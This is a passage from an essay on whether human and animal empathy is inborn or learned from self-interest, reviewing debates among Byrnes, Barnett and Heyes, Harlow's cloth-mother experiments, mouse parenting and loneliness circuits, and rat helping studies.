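The participants were also adults who already had empathy. Most people wince a little when a likeable character falls off a bike, even without being paid. Byrnes would also expect congruent training to increase empathy, since in his theory good feelings help the brain to see someone as a friend. The experiments are good evidence that benefits can strengthen or weaken concern for a particular individual, but they can't show that benefits could have created the capacity for concern.

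On the other hand, the training was brief and the stakes were low. A child depends on her family for years and has much more at stake than points. If a few cartoon scenes can shift people's choices even slightly, a childhood might shift them much more.

### Kindness that goes on paying

The reader who proposed the social-environment idea claims only that kindness keeps bringing benefits, not that people permanently internalise childhood lessons. Byrnes started driving because he correctly saw that his situation had changed. A young adult's life differs from a child's, but it is similar enough that being nice to one's parents still brings good results. If the benefit never ends, people have no reason to unlearn the value.

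Byrnes doubts that the reader really thinks people almost never gain by being unkind, and that claim would be hard to defend. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street can gain by keeping it. Someone whose rich aunt has already made her will, and is too ill to change it, can neglect her without losing the inheritance.

Rare exceptions hardly change the average benefit of being kind. Suppose kindness brings a benefit of 0.3 on nineteen occasions out of twenty and nothing on the twentieth, when nobody will find out. The average benefit is still 0.285. Someone who treats all twenty occasions alike will be almost as kind in secret as she would be if every occasion were public, and she will have learned this entirely from self-interest.

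But people can usually tell when nobody is watching. If her reward model has a second feature, present only on the secret occasions, and a learning rate of 0.1, she learns a separate value for secret kindness. After ten secret occasions, that value has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.1, while the value of public kindness remains close to 0.3. If she recomputes values from what she knows about consequences, she can lower the value of secret kindness without those ten occasions.

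The reader's answer works wherever people can't tell whether being kind will benefit them, and they often can't. A stranger someone helps today may be their landlord next month. But in the cases people find most moving, such as care for a dying relative, it is often clear to everyone that the carer will get nothing in return.

### Turning useful rules into moral ones

Barnett's theory that people turn useful rules into moral principles explains how good conduct could survive such cases. He thinks these principles stop people from turning on one another as soon as circumstances change. He also expects the principles to follow the incentives eventually, so his theory predicts that good behaviour will outlast the incentives that produced it, but only for a time.

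Byrnes agrees that behavior that always makes sense can become automatic. He gives the example of a morning when he didn't decide against shredding the cash in his wallet or planning a coup, because neither idea occurred to him. But he thinks such habits are fragile, since they last only until the person thinks of the alternative. Other useful habits, such as using a bookmark, don't survive a change in circumstances, so something besides usefulness must make people hesitate to steal when stealing would benefit them.

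Barnett replies that other people teach us which habits to see as moral. Adults teach children that it is wrong to punch someone in the face, but not that it is wrong to shred a dollar. He admits that this doesn't explain why people teach some things in moral terms and not others.

Byrnes doubts that parents control rewards well enough for this kind of teaching. They might praise a child a few times a day, and may do so by mistake when she has misbehaved without getting caught. They also can't see her thoughts. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he suggests that if she enjoys defiant thoughts, she might get a perfectly timed reward 3,000 times a day. The figure is only an illustration, but the comparison explains why he thinks children decide for themselves whom to learn from. In *Heritability*, he says they are especially likely to copy slightly older children and can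 later drop what they have copied.

Byrnes thinks the inborn drive for approval makes teaching work, and that the rules taught can be almost anything. He says that if the people you respect thought hopping backwards on one foot was cool, you probably would too. Other innate drives gently push the rules towards things like avoiding pain and bonding with friends.

A wish for approval could also lead to concern for others. Byrnes asks Barnett whether someone is being selfish if he comes to oppose genocide because his friends do, and then writes to politicians urging them to intervene in Myanmar. Barnett answers that most people who take such a position do care about the victims to some degree, beyond wanting to fit in. If so, the wish for approval can produce an unselfish motive that doesn't depend on any benefit from the victims. But the motive might not survive for long if his friends changed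 their minds. Byrnes thinks that most people whose respected friends admired genocide would admire it too.

*The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* examines a more direct way people might learn concern from one another. Participants watched videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation and rated their own empathic reactions. They then saw the ratings of two demonstrators, which the researchers had made up to show high or low empathy, and rated their reactions to other recipients. The paper concludes that people learn empathy by observing others. This kind of learning doesn't require any benefit from the person in pain, but these participants, too, were already capable of empathy.

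Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the idea that people inherit special machinery for learning and following social rules. Supporters of that idea have good examples of conduct that outlasts its benefit, which they take as evidence of an inborn motive to follow rules for their own sake. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again. In one-off experimental games with anonymous partners, they give away more money than they have to, and some pay to punish a cheat who has done them no harm.

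The tipper is also a problem for Byrnes's claim that adults don't over-generalise, because she leaves a tip even though she knows she won't be back. Byrnes can answer that the tipper takes pride in doing the right thing, and that this pride comes from the drive for approval. But a defender of case C can reply that she learned to tip where it benefited her and kept doing it elsewhere.

Heyes proposes that following rules depends partly on general learning processes, which people inherit and share with many other species. She thinks it also depends on explicit ways of thinking about rules, which children build from reasoning and mindreading as they interact with others. She calls the result a cognitive gadget. She presents this as an unproven theory that researchers can test against the view that rule-following is inherited.

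Heyes's theory would supply part of what Barnett's lacks. Children would learn to treat some conduct as wrong, without an inborn mechanism for rules, because the people around them follow, enforce and talk about rules. But general learning still needs rewards. Heyes's theory is compatible with either the strict account, in which other people's approval matters to a child because it leads to food and comfort, or the minimal-drive account, in which approval matters because smiles and company are rewarding in themselves.

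It also suggests a different reason good conduct lasts. She thinks parents, teachers, politicians and lawyers have to sustain people's capacity for following rules, and that each generation has to rebuild it. If so, adults behave well partly because other people still respond to what they do, not only because of what they learned as children. That is closer to the reader's claim that kindness keeps benefiting the person who is kind than to Byrnes's case C.

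### Caring for someone who can't repay

A man looks after his father, who has dementia, no longer recognises him and has no money to leave. He may be acting out of duty or fear of what the neighbours would think, or he may want his father to be comfortable for his father's sake. Batson found that people who feel empathic concern sometimes help less when helping would do harm later, which is some evidence that the last kind of motive exists.

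Even conclusive evidence wouldn't show whether the son's motive came from an inborn circuit or from learning as a boy that good things happened when his father was well, but the two explanations differ in how long his concern should last. An inborn circuit would sustain it for as long as he thinks of his father as someone close to him, while a learned value would shrink with every unrewarded day. If he sees his father once a day and his learning rate is 0.02, less than a thousandth of the value is left after a year. To keep about half of it for ten years, he would need a learning rate of about 0.0002.

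A rate that low would also have made his concern develop very slowly. If he had one chance a day to learn as a child, he would have reached only 20 per cent of the full value by the age of three, yet three-year-olds already bring toys to crying friends. By eighteen he would have reached about 73 per cent, which may seem plausible.

The strict account could avoid this difficulty if people learned quickly in childhood and slowly afterwards, as they seem to with accents. That pattern of learning would be inborn, but it wouldn't be a social drive. Defenders of the account would then have to explain why concern for others persists as an accent does, when so much else that people learn as children does not.

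## What starts the learning: infant care, touch and smiling

Before a newborn can learn that she is better off when other people are well, somebody has to feed her, hold her and respond when she cries, even though she can do very little for them. The idea that a very social environment teaches concern therefore assumes that babies have carers, without explaining why those carers care. If they care because of an inborn drive to look after babies, empathy still depends on an innate social drive.

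In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*, the reader who proposed the idea accepts that something inborn has to make a very social environment likely. The reader concludes that self-interested learning may then contribute to empathy alongside social instincts.

Under the learning rule, a mother and baby would find it hard to learn to value each other if they started from 0. Suppose a mother places a value of 0 on her baby's wellbeing. The baby brings her no food or safety, so the reward is 0, the prediction error is 0 and the value stays at 0. She has no reason to feed the baby, so the baby learns nothing good about her either. Neither value would rise, and without food the baby would die within days.

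If the mother gets an inborn reward of 0.3 whenever her baby seems contented, and her learning rate is 0.1, the value she places on its contentment reaches about 0.2 after ten such occasions. But she has to pick the baby up and feed it at least once to discover the reward, so an inborn reward works better with an inborn tendency to approach babies.

If defenders of the strict account say that the mother learned to care when she was a child, they must then explain why her own mother cared for her. A mother also has a selfish reason to nurse, because it relieves the pain of full breasts. But she could relieve it by hand, and her pain gives fathers and grandmothers no selfish reason to care for the baby. Neighbours might punish her for neglect, but then we would need to explain why they mind.

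A defender of the self-interest view could still argue that adults have an inborn drive to care for babies, while the babies themselves learn concern from food and comfort alone. Empathy would then depend on an innate social drive in the parent rather than in the child who is learning. To rule this out, we need evidence that infants also find contact with others rewarding in itself.

### Why parents look after babies

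Byrnes asks why evolution would give people inborn drives to eat and to avoid pain but not one to care for children. He says mice obviously have such a drive, involving particular hormones and groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

The best-known of these cells contain the signalling molecule galanin and lie in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females and parents of both sexes look after them. When researchers at Harvard destroyed the galanin cells, mice of both sexes became much worse at parenting. When they used light to switch the cells on in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them. Later work found that one branch of these cells promotes grooming, while another, which runs to the brain's dopamine system, makes mice try harder to reach pups.

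Virgin female mice can't have learned to look after pups from the benefits of raising their own, because they haven't had any. Virgin males groomed pups only when researchers shone light into their brains, so they probably hadn't already learned that pups were worth grooming. Mice get better at parenting with practice, but they don't seem to learn the motive from being rewarded with food or safety.

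Humans also have a preoptic area, and it may do a similar job, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can do these experiments on people. Fathers and adoptive parents can become devoted to babies, so pregnancy can't be essential. Parents also receive a lot of advice and social pressure, so their devotion alone doesn't show how much of the motive is inborn.

Oxytocin, the hormone people often credit for parental love, seems to promote parental care in some animals without being the drive itself. It makes the womb contract during birth and releases milk during nursing, and it also acts within the brain. Oxytocin delivered to the brain can make female rats that have never had pups start mothering, if they are first given oestrogen. But mice that can't make oxytocin still look after their pups, which starve only because their mothers can't release milk. Experiments in which people inhale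 oxytocin have had inconsistent results, and researchers disagree about how much of the inhaled hormone reaches the brain.

### The cloth mother and the wire mother

In the 1950s, most psychologists explained a baby's love for her mother much as the strict learned account explains concern for her. According to *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), they thought that people's basic motives were things like hunger, thirst and pain, and that a baby came to love her mother because she associated her mother with relief from them.

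Harlow, an American psychologist, thought learning from food couldn't explain why love lasts. Many experiments had shown that almost anything can acquire value by accompanying food, but that this value fades fairly quickly once the food stops. A child's affection for her mother lasts for life and extends to other people, although her mother stops feeding her. Sixty-six years later, Byrnes made much the same objection to the idea that concern is learned from benefits, and both men concluded that something other than food must be involved.

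To test whether love comes from feeding, Harlow gave eight newborn rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers each, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in soft terry cloth. Four infants got all their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother. If love does come from feeding, each group should have preferred the mother that fed it.

Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother, and the preference lasted throughout 165 days of automatic recording. The infants fed by the wire mother spent less time on her as they grew older, even though each meal was another chance to learn to love her. In a 1960 film, transcribed in Comer's *"Wire Mothers" and Attachment*, Harlow introduces one of these infants, baby 106, which spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and less than one hour on the wire mother.

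The monkeys also went to the cloth mother for comfort. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow describes frightening them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward, beating a drum. A few ran to the wire mother at first but soon left her for the cloth one. After clinging to her and rubbing against her, they turned to look at the bear, and some went over to it. Monkeys that had known only a wire mother got no comfort from her when Harlow put them in a strange room. They ran to a wall, held their heads and rocked.

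Warmth doesn't seem to explain the preference. Most of the infants left a heated pad for an unheated cloth mother as soon as they could climb onto her, and heating her didn't seem to make her more attractive. Harlow noted that his laboratory was always comfortably warm, so a cold room might have given a different result.

A defender of the food theory could say that the wire mother was a poor test because it had no moods and always had milk, so the infant could learn nothing about whether its mother was well. But by the learning rule, the infant should still have come to value the wire mother's presence, since every meal depended on it. Perhaps the infant did when it was hungry, but once full it had nothing more to gain there and went back to the cloth mother, which shows sensible learning rather than love.

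### What the monkeys learned from touch

Infant monkeys appear to be born liking the feel of cloth, since Harlow saw one respond to a cloth pad at one day old. They have to learn to like the sight of a particular cloth mother, so testing that preference can show what infants learn from touch. Harlow put monkeys in a box with a small door they could open to look outside. They opened it about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another monkey, but no more often to see the wire mother than to see an empty chamber. Monkeys raised with no artificial mother showed no preference between the cloth and wire mothers.

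Later, Harlow covered the cloth mother with a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset when they couldn't reach her, but they soon settled, explored the room and brought objects back to the box. They were slightly more distressed than when they could hold her and far less than when she was absent. The sight of her alone had come to reassure them.

The attachment also lasted. Monkeys separated from the cloth mother at about five and a half months showed little or no loss of responsiveness even after 18 months apart. For at least the first six months of the separation, though, Harlow kept testing the monkeys by returning them to her in a strange room, where they clung to her. Each test renewed the reward for a few minutes, so the result doesn't quite show a learned value surviving without reward.

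Timing mattered too. Harlow kept four monkeys away from other monkeys and from all mothers, real or artificial, for about eight months. When he gave them both artificial mothers, they were afraid at first but soon spent 8 to 10 hours a day on the cloth one and less than an hour on the wire one. Monkeys raised with the cloth mother from birth spent nearly twice as long on her, and the four monkeys quickly lost interest in her when Harlow took her away. The strict account needs early learning to be fast and lasting in this way to explain how concern could outlive its benefits. However, Harlow tested only four monkeys this way, and they had learned from touch rather than food.

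The monkeys wanted to be with the cloth mother, but this was not concern for its well-being. It had no feelings to care about, and the monkeys sometimes bit and tore at its cover.

Harlow's laboratory later found that many female monkeys raised without real mothers ignored or attacked their first babies. So an inborn drive to care for infants may still need a reasonable upbringing to work, at least in monkeys.

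### Bowlby's answer

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby rejected the food theory at about the same time. Harlow mentions Bowlby's idea of "primary object-clinging", an inborn need for close physical contact that the infant first directs at the mother. Bowlby argued that a baby's tie to her mother grows out of several inborn responses: sucking, clinging, following, crying and smiling. He thought evolution had favoured these responses because they kept infants close to someone who could protect them.

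Bowlby's list includes ways for a baby to change what her mother does. A human newborn can't follow her mother or cling to her as a monkey can, but she can cry until her mother comes. Crying helps only if the mother is inclined to come, so Bowlby's theory also requires an inborn drive in the mother. The theory explains how crying and the mother's response could have evolved together. If mothers already respond a little, crying helps babies survive. Once babies cry, more responsive mothers have more surviving children.

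### Touch and loneliness

People have nerve fibres, called C-tactile fibres, that seem well suited to gentle stroking. They lie mostly in hairy skin and respond best to stroking at about 1 to 10 centimetres per second, which is also roughly the speed people find most pleasant. Parents tend to stroke their babies at about this speed without being told to. The fibres carry signals at only about a metre per second, so the signal from a stroke on the forearm takes most of a second to reach the brain, which is too slow to help with handling tools but fast enough for affectionate touch.

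These findings make it plausible that people are born finding touch rewarding, though the adults who rate the strokes have had decades to associate touch with comfort. Studies of mice give a better idea of what an inborn drive for touch might do in the brain.

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied whether the need for company works like hunger. They separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent interacting with its sister. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

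The researchers found two groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the same small region that contains the parenting cells. The first group was active while a mouse was alone, and its activity dropped when company arrived. When the researchers switched these cells on in mice that already had company, the mice sought more. Mice also avoided a chamber where these cells were switched on, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. The second group became active when mice were reunited, and mice preferred a chamber where the researchers switched it on. Cells in the second group connect directly to the first, and most are a type that inhibits other cells. Reunion also released dopamine in one of the brain's main reward areas.

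To find out how a mouse knows it is alone, the researchers put a perforated divider across the cage. The mice could hear and smell their sisters through it but couldn't touch them. After three days, they were as eager for company as mice that had been entirely alone. Mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company. Sight seemed to matter little, since blind and sighted mice of the same strain behaved alike.

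Drawing on Harlow's work, the team then built two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth. Isolated mice from the most sociable strain preferred the cloth tunnel, but mice with company did not. After 30 trips through the cloth tunnel, isolated mice were less eager to meet their sisters, while 30 trips through the bare tunnel made no difference. Brushing against the cloth inhibited more than 90 per cent of the recorded loneliness cells and activated about 35 per cent of the reunion cells.

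A cloth tube therefore satisfies some of a mouse's need for company. This kind of drive can bring animals together, but it can't be a response to a companion's feelings, because the tube has none.

It is harder to say how much of the drive is inborn. The cells belong to particular genetic types and are in a fixed place, and six strains of mice differed greatly in how strongly they reacted to isolation, so genes clearly matter. But the mice were adults that had grown up with others, and they may have learned to associate soft touch with warmth and milk. Harlow's monkeys are better evidence on this point, because some of them got all their milk from the wire mother and still preferred the cloth one. Mice from a less sociable strain didn't prefer the soft tunnel even after longer isolation.

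Oxytocin also has a role in loneliness. Isolation activated cells that make it, and when Liu and colleagues blocked its effects during isolation, mice were less keen on company afterwards. But the loneliness and reunion cells didn't respond to pups the way they did to being alone or reunited, which suggests that the drive for company is separate from the one for parenting. Byrnes agrees, and in *Social drives 1* he cites this research and lists loneliness, love and play as having their own circuits, separate from the compassion and spite circuit.

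Evidence in people is more limited. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness*, a review, reports that lonelier people show more activity in a reward area of the brain when they look at pictures of people close to them. We would expect this if loneliness makes company more rewarding, as hunger makes food more rewarding. But the people in the pictures were already important to them, so we can't tell from this finding whether the reward is inborn or learned. The review also reports that long-term loneliness can make people worse at approaching others, whereas hungry people rarely lose interest in food.

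### Smiles

Newborns smile in their sleep, but they usually start smiling at people when they are six to eight weeks old. Babies born early tend to start later after birth, so the timing seems to depend mainly on their age since conception. Their extra weeks of practice with people don't seem to help much.

Babies born blind also begin to smile in their first months, usually at a familiar voice or when somebody touches them. They can't have copied the expression. Their smiles are often brief at first, so seeing other people smile back may help sighted babies smile for longer.

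This is good evidence that producing a smile is inborn, but a smile can start learning only if seeing it is rewarding. Adults seem to find smiles rewarding. When first-time mothers see their own baby smile, brain areas involved in reward become active, and people playing games for money will accept a lower chance of winning to see a genuine smile. But adults have already seen thousands of smiles from people who then treated them well, so they may have learned to find smiles rewarding.

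Touch is more likely than smiling to start a baby's learning, and she may come to like smiles because smiling people pick her up. Harlow's monkeys began to explore their artificial mothers' faces only at about three months, long after they had started clinging to them, and Harlow says human infants are also slow to respond to what they see. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns, though, so they may have some inborn interest in faces.

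Someone has to look after a baby for six weeks before she smiles at her parents, so her smiles can't start the parents' care. After that, they could help keep the parents going, since by then the parents are probably short of sleep and have had little else in return.

### The same problem with approval

A reader raised a similar starting problem about Byrnes's own idea of Approval Reward, the pleasure of being well thought of. Byrnes uses it to explain why people follow social norms and punish those who break them. The reader agreed that it explains why someone would be honest among people who value honesty, but asked why that person would punish a liar.

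If everyone knows that people punish what they disapprove of, someone who punishes a liar shows that she values honesty, and her friends will approve. If nobody has ever seen this happen, nobody has reason to expect approval, so nobody punishes and there is never an example to learn from. Approval can therefore keep punishment going, but something else has to start it. The reader thought that sympathy for victims might start the punishment of harmful acts. It wouldn't explain why people also punish harmless ones, such as dressing badly, unless they had over-generalised from the harmful ones.

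Byrnes answered in two steps, starting with a conflict that has nothing to do with approval. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth as more of an "enemy", and Alice gets angry and punishes her.

Next, everyone notices that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, and starts to use anger as a clue to what a person values. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry at Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will conclude that Carol favors baggy jeans. Carol expects this and enjoys it, so she now has a reason to punish Ella for something that harms nobody. The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes could explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

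The same kind of answer wouldn't fully work for the strict account, because Byrnes's first step depends on a social drive. A mother might first hold her baby for selfish reasons, such as relieving her full breasts, and the baby's learning could start from there, much as Alice's entirely self-interested wish for pizza sets off a social habit that later spreads far beyond food. But Alice's disappointment turns into a wish to see Beth suffer only because an inborn circuit treats friends and enemies differently. Without that circuit, she would simply want Beth to stop talking about sushi.

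A mother's selfish motive has the same weakness. It would make her want to empty her breasts when they were full, so a baby who needed comfort at any other time would have to wait.

### From wanting a hug to wanting her mother to be happy

The strict learned account is wrong if children need inborn rewards for touch, smiles or company to develop concern, or if their parents need an inborn drive to care for them. It's hard to see how a human baby could survive without that parental drive, and the work on monkeys makes it likely that infants have social drives too. But these drives don't respond to another person's feelings, so they are consistent with the minimal-drive account.

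Cuddles may even help where food teaches a child little about valuing her mother's happiness. The child whose dinner hardly depended on her mother's mood valued her mother's happiness at only 0.05. Suppose a cuddle is worth 0.5 to her, and her mother gives one on 90 per cent of good days but only 30 per cent of bad ones. That difference adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, raising the value of her mother's happiness to 0.35.

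If a child is born finding touch rewarding, it has a good reason to want its mother happy even when she feeds it reliably.

Touch and smiles can also keep rewarding a person after other benefits stop. A man whose father has dementia won't get money or advice from him, but the father may still smile when his son holds his hand. If the smile and the touch are rewarding in themselves, the value the son places on his father's comfort needn't disappear.

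The rewards of touch and smiling best explain how people learn to care about those close enough to touch or smile at. Even if the brain can extend these rewards to absent people, they don't easily explain why a son would worry about a father who is unconscious in a hospital abroad. The size of the reward also limits how much concern people can learn from it.

### Parental care as the origin of empathy

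Batson's preferred explanation of concern for strangers starts from parental care. This does not settle the question in favour of an inborn drive, because parental care could lead to empathy in several ways that support different accounts.

The parental drive might only provide the right environment for learning. Parents feed and hold their children, who would learn to care about other people from that care. The children would not need a parental drive of their own to learn this, though they would probably have one by the time they had babies.

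The drive to care for infants might also influence a child directly, long before she becomes a parent. Virgin female mice look after pups, so a parental circuit can work before an animal has young of its own. If such a circuit makes it rewarding to comfort a crying baby, a child might learn to comfort a crying friend too. This would fit the minimal-drive account, because the child would be born with a response to babies and would learn to extend it to other people.

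Evolution might instead have changed the parental circuit so that it responds to distress in friends and strangers as well as babies. This is the innate-concern account. The child would no longer need to learn that a friend is like a baby, and the changed circuit might work quite differently from the original.

Parental care can't be enough to produce general empathy. Mothers in all mammal species, even the most solitary, feed their young milk, yet the reader who proposed the social-environment idea says that territorial mammals don't show general empathy. If so, a mother's drive to care can stay limited to her own offspring for millions of years, and something else must have widened it in humans. Living in groups is an obvious candidate, but it could have worked through evolution, through what children learn from the people around them, or both.

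Experiments on mice could test whether they use the parental circuit when they respond to distressed companions. If they do, destroying the galanin cells should make them less likely to comfort an injured cagemate as well as less likely to care for pups. If they still comfort adults as much as before, the motive probably comes from somewhere else.

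## What experiments on rats and mice show

Researchers can control how rats and mice are raised, in ways they can't with children, and then test whether the animals help others. They can choose which animals a pup grows up with, whether it has ever felt a shock, and what it gains by helping. Laboratory rats also usually have all the food they want, so they have no reason to value a companion as a source of food. However, researchers can only infer an animal's motives from its behaviour.

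### Catching fear from another rat

In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food, then gave shocks to another rat nearby. The trained rats pressed less while they watched, according to the review *The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models*. Giving up food could be a sign of concern, but a rat that is simply frightened might also stop pressing.

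In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011), Atsak, Orre and colleagues tested whether rats react more to a cagemate's shocks if they have been shocked themselves. They gave some female rats four one-second shocks. Two days later, in a different chamber, each rat watched through a perforated divider while its cagemate received five longer shocks. Rats that had been shocked themselves froze, as frightened rats do. Rats that had never been shocked didn't freeze significantly more than they had before their cagemate's shocks began. Previously shocked rats didn't either when a plastic sheet protected their cagemates from the current, so the noise of the equipment wasn't the cause.

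The proposed explanation is that a rat learns to associate its own squeals and alarm scent with pain, so the same sounds and smells from another rat later bring back some of the fear. Heyes explains newborns' crying in the same way. If this is right, emotional contagion can develop from the learner's own pain alone, as the strict learned account requires. But the watching rat may have taken the noise as a warning that it was about to get a shock, and been afraid only for itself. Yet the experienced rats spent more time near the divider than the other rats did, which is odd if they only wanted to get away.

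Other results are less consistent. Atsak and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice that had never been shocked froze when another mouse was, and suggest that stronger or more frequent shocks might have made their own inexperienced rats freeze too. In *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition of a Shared Experience*, mice that had felt shocks froze when strangers were shocked as well as when cagemates were. By contrast, *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* describes mice that writhed more from stomach pain when a cagemate was in pain beside them, but not when the mouse beside them came from a different cage. In *Conformity-like behaviour in mice observing the freezing of other mice*, observers froze no more when a cagemate received shocks, although they sniffed its cage more afterwards.

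Freezing together might also be mimicry, with no shared feeling behind it. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* raises this possibility, but notes that observers in similar experiments still froze when they returned to the same place alone two days later. This later freezing shows that the observers had learned to be afraid and weren't just mimicking, since there was nobody to copy.

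### Freeing a trapped cagemate

Helping is better evidence of concern than freezing, because it changes the other animal's situation. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a plastic tube that only the free rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube, typically after about a week. Only 5 of 40 control rats did. Their tube was empty or held a toy rat, and some of the rats with an empty tube had a free cagemate behind a screen.

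The researchers then added a second tube containing five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes about equally quickly and ate 3.5 chips on average, leaving the rest to their cagemates. When the first tube was empty, they ate 4.8. The free rats may not have shared on purpose, since the freed cagemates may have got to some of the chocolate first. A later study with a different design, *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, found no evidence that rats share food altruistically.

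A smaller test gives more direct evidence on whether helping fades when it brings no benefit. The researchers changed the arena so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate compartment, where its rescuer couldn't reach it. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door spent about four weeks with a trapped cagemate and about four with an empty tube, in either order. They gradually stopped opening the empty tube but kept freeing the cagemate. Under the prediction-error rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, the learned value of opening the door would fall to about 6 per cent of its original level after 27 sessions without reward. So either the learning was much slower than that, or something about the cagemate's release was still rewarding.

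A rat that has learned to dislike the sounds and smells of a trapped cagemate's distress can end them by opening the door, and that relief could keep it helping. But if no pain ever follows those sounds, the dislike should fade and the helping should stop. An inborn dislike would last longer. Alarm calls alone are unlikely to be the signal, since they appeared in only about 15 per cent of the sound samples from sessions with a trapped cagemate. Atsak and colleagues also found that recordings of rats' ultrasonic calls caused no more freezing than control sounds did.

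Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats free their cagemates to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Only the second motive would be prosocial concern.

### Does the rescuer want company?

*No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case that a rat may open the door because it wants company. It cites two experiments in which untrained rats could only release the trapped rat into a more distant chamber, and didn't keep opening the door. The nine rats in the 2011 test had first spent 12 days freeing cagemates they could then join, so they may have kept opening the door because their expectation of company faded slowly.

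It is also unclear how much a trapped rat minds. Rats and mice burrow, and a plastic tube is a bit like a tunnel. Nugroho and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats spent ten minutes locked in a tube and, once out, learned to press a lever to get back in. In their own work, they locked rats in a tube for at least 18 minutes of each of four 20-minute sessions. In a fifth session, the tube was open and the rats could move freely. They spent more time in and near the tube than chance would predict, but rats that like an open tube may still dislike being locked in one.

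Free rats helped least when the trapped rats' distress was clearest. In another experiment that Nugroho and colleagues cite, the trapped rats were in a cylinder too small to turn round in. They struggled, urinated and defecated, and the free rats kept away. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rats help in proportion to need. It fits better with Byrnes's expectation that people will avoid a friend whose suffering they find unpleasant.

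Two results suggest that rats help because of distress rather than a desire for company. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given an anti-anxiety drug didn't free a trapped cagemate, but they still opened a tube to get chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them unable to open doors or uninterested in rewards. In the same paper, rats opened a door to let a soaked companion out of a pool of water into their own dry compartment. They left the door shut when the pool was dry, although a rat that only wanted company should have opened it then too.

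But a wish to end distress can still be selfish. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which some rats could retreat to a dark room, away from their trapped cagemate. These rats took longer to free the cagemate than rats with nowhere to go. Rats therefore seem to help at least partly to relieve their own discomfort, which they can also do by leaving.

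Rats probably help for several reasons at once. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had repeatedly freed a companion from a box kept opening it even when it was empty, so opening it had apparently become habitual or rewarding in itself. Rescue also may not require much feeling. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants, points out that ants behave much like the rats when they dig and bite at a trap holding a nestmate.

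### Rats raised by another strain

The strongest evidence about upbringing comes from *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014). The researchers used white Sprague-Dawley rats and black-and-white Long-Evans rats. The free rat was always white, but they varied which rats it had lived with. They counted it as a helper if it opened the door on at least three days, including two in a row.

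| What the white rat had experienced | Trapped rat | Became helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with the trapped rat | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived only with white rats | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived only with white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lived with the trapped rat | Black-and-white cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Lived for about two weeks with one black-and-white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
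| Grew up from birth among black-and-white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up from birth among black-and-white rats | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

Altogether, 34 of 47 rats helped when they were familiar with the trapped rat's strain, compared with 5 of 24 when they weren't. Rats evidently aren't born preferring to help their own strain.

Two weeks with a single companion were enough to make most rats help strangers that resembled it. A reward model would generalise in this way if it assigned some of the companion's value to features that the companion shared with other rats, such as its smell. The earlier arithmetic about a child and the helpful people she knows works the same way.

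The companion gave the rat warmth and contact, and most of the mixed pairs were asleep in a huddle within an hour of meeting. It didn't provide food, since these rats always had plenty. Warmth is a self-interested reward even on the narrow reading, so it could be the reward in the strict account. Contact and company fit the minimal-drive account better. On Byrnes's account, the good weeks would have moved the friend-or-enemy setting towards "friend". The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because every companion provided warmth, contact and company at once.

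The fostered rats' behavior counts somewhat against Millidge's prediction that empathy follows resemblance to oneself. The rats were white and presumably smelled like white rats, yet they ignored white strangers. Perhaps they had learned to represent themselves as similar to the family they grew up in.

The fostering result is also less certain than the rest. Only one of the eight fostered rats tested with a white stranger helped it, compared with five of the eight tested with a stranger of the other strain. If fostered rats were equally likely to help either strain, a difference at least this large would still occur about 12 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The fostered rats were also more anxious, and those that helped took longer to start. That can't easily explain why they preferred one strain, since both groups had the same upbringing.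 The one that helped a white stranger had spent longer with a white littermate than any of the others, and was the only one that had been with a white littermate after its eyes opened. This fits the general pattern, but it is evidence from a single rat.

Preference for familiar strains may come with age. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, found only one that compared ages. In that study, adolescent rats freed trapped rats more quickly and consistently than adults did, and didn't favour their own group. If this holds up, young rats start out helping broadly and narrow their help later. That would fit Millidge's account if learning reduces an initial spillover, but it would also fit the view that rats are born with a general tendency to help and learn whom to exclude.

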